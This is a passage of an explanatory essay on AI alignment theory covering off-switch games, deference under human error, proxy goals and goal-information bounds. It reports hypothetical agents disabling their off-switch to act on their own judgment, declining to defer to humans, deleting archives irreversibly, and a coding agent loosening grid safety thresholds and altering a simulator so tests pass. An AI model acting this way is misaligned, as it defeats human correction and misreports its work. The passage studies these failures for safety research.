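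An agent needs a more accurate prior when its actions are irreversible. Suppose it assigns a 0.1% probability to an archive being irreplaceable, and the archive is in fact irreplaceable. With the usual payoffs of +10 for deleting a replaceable archive and −20 for deleting an irreplaceable one, deletion looks bad only once this probability exceeds one third. If each new piece of evidence is three times as likely when the archive is irreplaceable, the agent needs six pieces to pass that threshold. But at the start it expects waiting to prevent a loss of only 0.02, so if waiting reduces the payoff by more than that, it deletes the archive immediately. If the deletion were reversible, the agent could restore the files after the sixth piece of evidence.

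Russell's reply therefore works only if the prior includes the truth. Any positive probability is enough when acts are reversible and informative evidence keeps arriving, but for an irreversible act the probability must be high enough when the agent decides. Assistance-game theorems, such as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's, usually avoid the problem by assuming that both players have the correct prior over goals.

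### Disabling the switch to learn

As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged, an agent with another source of information about the human's wishes might disable its switch and learn from that source instead. It gains nothing by this if the human never errs. But suppose the human gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the agent can scan the archive. It is sure that the scan always identifies irreplaceable files. With the original odds of 60 to 40, it can do one of three things:

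| Plan | Value if the scan is perfect | Value if it misses half of the irreplaceable archives |
|---|---|---|
| Ask without scanning | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Scan, then ask before deleting what looks like clutter | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Disable the switch, scan, then delete what looks like clutter | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The agent expects to gain 0.6 by disabling the switch, because the human can then no longer block good deletions by mistake. If the agent is wrong to trust the scan, the human ends up 3 worse off than if the agent had scanned and asked. With a hundred archives to clear, the agent expects to gain 60, but a fault in the scan could lead it to destroy many of them before anyone finds a way to intervene.

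### Listening without deferring

The agent in this example is willing to hear the human's opinion but not to be bound by it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that the off-switch theorem makes the two look more alike than they are. Good's theorem concerns an agent that receives information and then chooses freely, whereas an agent that defers gives up the choice after receiving the information.

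In Neth's example, an assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking Alice and doing what she says is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, this is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, doing what she says is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said.

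This is the same condition on human error as in the off-switch game, but Neth gives several reasons to expect such errors. The assistant may mishear Alice, she may lie strategically, or she may deceive herself about what she wants. Designers could make the assistant ignore these possibilities, but it would then be bad at any task that requires an accurate model of people.

Neth identifies three assumptions behind the theorem:

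- the agent maximises expected utility;
- it is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule;
- it has perfect access to the human's actual preferences.

The hotel example drops only the last one. Without the others, the agent may not want free information at all. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse evidence because it could be misleading. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers can also prefer not to know. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and a capable agent should recognise that its updating might fail. Neth cites a proof that any such doubt can make it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

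That proof doesn't show how often such situations arise, so it is weak evidence about any particular agent. The hotel example is more worrying because misleading answers are common and a rate of 1.2% is low. The example also undermines a main attraction of the off-switch game, which is that designers could rely on deference when they couldn't write down the right reward function. If people sometimes give misleading answers, deference depends on the prior, which may be just as hard to get right. Neth applies this to Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. An agent confident enough in the plan would carry it out without asking.

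### Goals that leave something out

Russell also told Yudkowsky that a small error in the goal might be harmless, because if the agent's goal gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do much better than on their own. This may be true if the error has small effects, but an error that looks small in the goal's specification can do enormous harm.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world with several attributes that people value, such as a website's advertising revenue, content diversity and community well-being. More of any attribute is always better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The designer gives the robot a proxy, a goal that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then moves resources to wherever they increase the proxy.

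Suppose people value free disk space x and complete records y, and their utility is

U = (1 − 2^(−x)) + (1 − 2^(−y))

with x + y at most 0. The zero points are arbitrary, so either quantity can be negative. At first, space is scarce (x = −2) and records are plentiful (y = 2), so U is −2.25. A robot that maximises space alone does good work until both are 0 and U has risen to 0. If it continues to x = 5 and y = −5, U falls to −30, and at x = 10 and y = −10 it is about −1,022. Over those last five units, the extra space is worth only 0.03 to people, but a robot that counts only space has no reason to stop.

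Theorem 2 of the paper gives two conditions under which the robot eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, however low. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. The result covers every proxy that increases with the attributes it includes but omits at least one, whatever method the robot uses to optimise it. Harm can be unbounded only if an attribute can fall without limit. If the records can't fall below −3, for example, U never drops below about −6.

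If the robot leaves every attribute the proxy doesn't mention unchanged, any improvement in a suitably chosen proxy is a real improvement. But under this restriction the robot may be unable to improve anything. In the disk example, it can't free any space without giving up records, so if it has to preserve them, it does nothing. Impact penalties are meant to achieve something similar without a list of attributes.

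### More capable agents

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much information a designer must put into a fixed goal to make it safe for a very capable agent. The goal depends only on outcomes, but an outcome can be an entire history of observations, so the model includes lasting effects. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. People could patch this goal once they understood the problem, but a catastrophic blackout might come first.

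Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about what people value:

bits ≥ D(V, v) / p

Here V is the lowest acceptable average value, and v is slightly above what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v, which measures how far apart V and v are. If a capable agent aims for the most attainable single outcome, it succeeds with probability p on average. When p is small, the designer has to identify many acceptable outcomes, because the agent will be unable to reach most of them.

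Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might need millions or billions of them. The conclusion depends heavily on such estimates. If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which a designer could easily supply. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Real agents can generalise more flexibly, so the theorems don't prove that every practical goal is unsafe.

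Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities can make even a poor goal useful. Under a mild condition, however little information is available, some combination of goal and limit makes the agent do better than one that knows nothing about the world or about what people value. The limit keeps the agent's behaviour close to that of the uninformed one. But the theorem doesn't show where to set the limit, and designers can't safely find it by trial and error if exceeding it once would cause a catastrophe.

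### Updating the goal

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy as circumstances change. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive version, the human sees the state of the world at regular intervals and then sends a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. This isn't enough by itself, because a robot could destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny improvement in the proxy. In the worst case, the human should therefore switch it off immediately.

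Theorem 3 therefore assumes that the robot is efficient: it gives up attributes missing from the proxy only to gain as much as possible of those included. The human includes the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. Small improvements in this proxy are then real improvements, and people never end up worse off than when they started, as long as the robot can't move too far before the next update.

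The guarantee requires slow change. Suppose the robot in the disk example moves one unit from records to space each day. A human who checks daily can stop it after two days, at the best possible state. If the first check comes after five days, U has fallen from −2.25 to about −6.

In this model the limits on resources depend only on the present state, so the robot can undo any action by returning to an earlier state. But the proof of steady improvement does not depend on this, because it compares each state only with the one at the last update. The proof would still work if lost records could never be recovered, provided that U included the long-run value of keeping them and the human took this into account when choosing the proxy. The robot would also have to lose the records gradually, because no schedule of updates can help if it deletes the whole archive with one command.

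Reversibility matters more for reaching the best state and recovering from mistakes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot eventually reaches the best possible state if the human updates the proxy regularly and the robot leaves alone any attributes the proxy doesn't mention. They also assume that the robot doesn't hinder the updates and that the human always knows which attributes matter most. In the disk example, a robot that starts with too much space and too few records can reach the best state only by restoring records. If the human reacts a day late, U falls to −0.5. The next update can bring U back to 0 if the records are recoverable, but otherwise U stays at −0.5.
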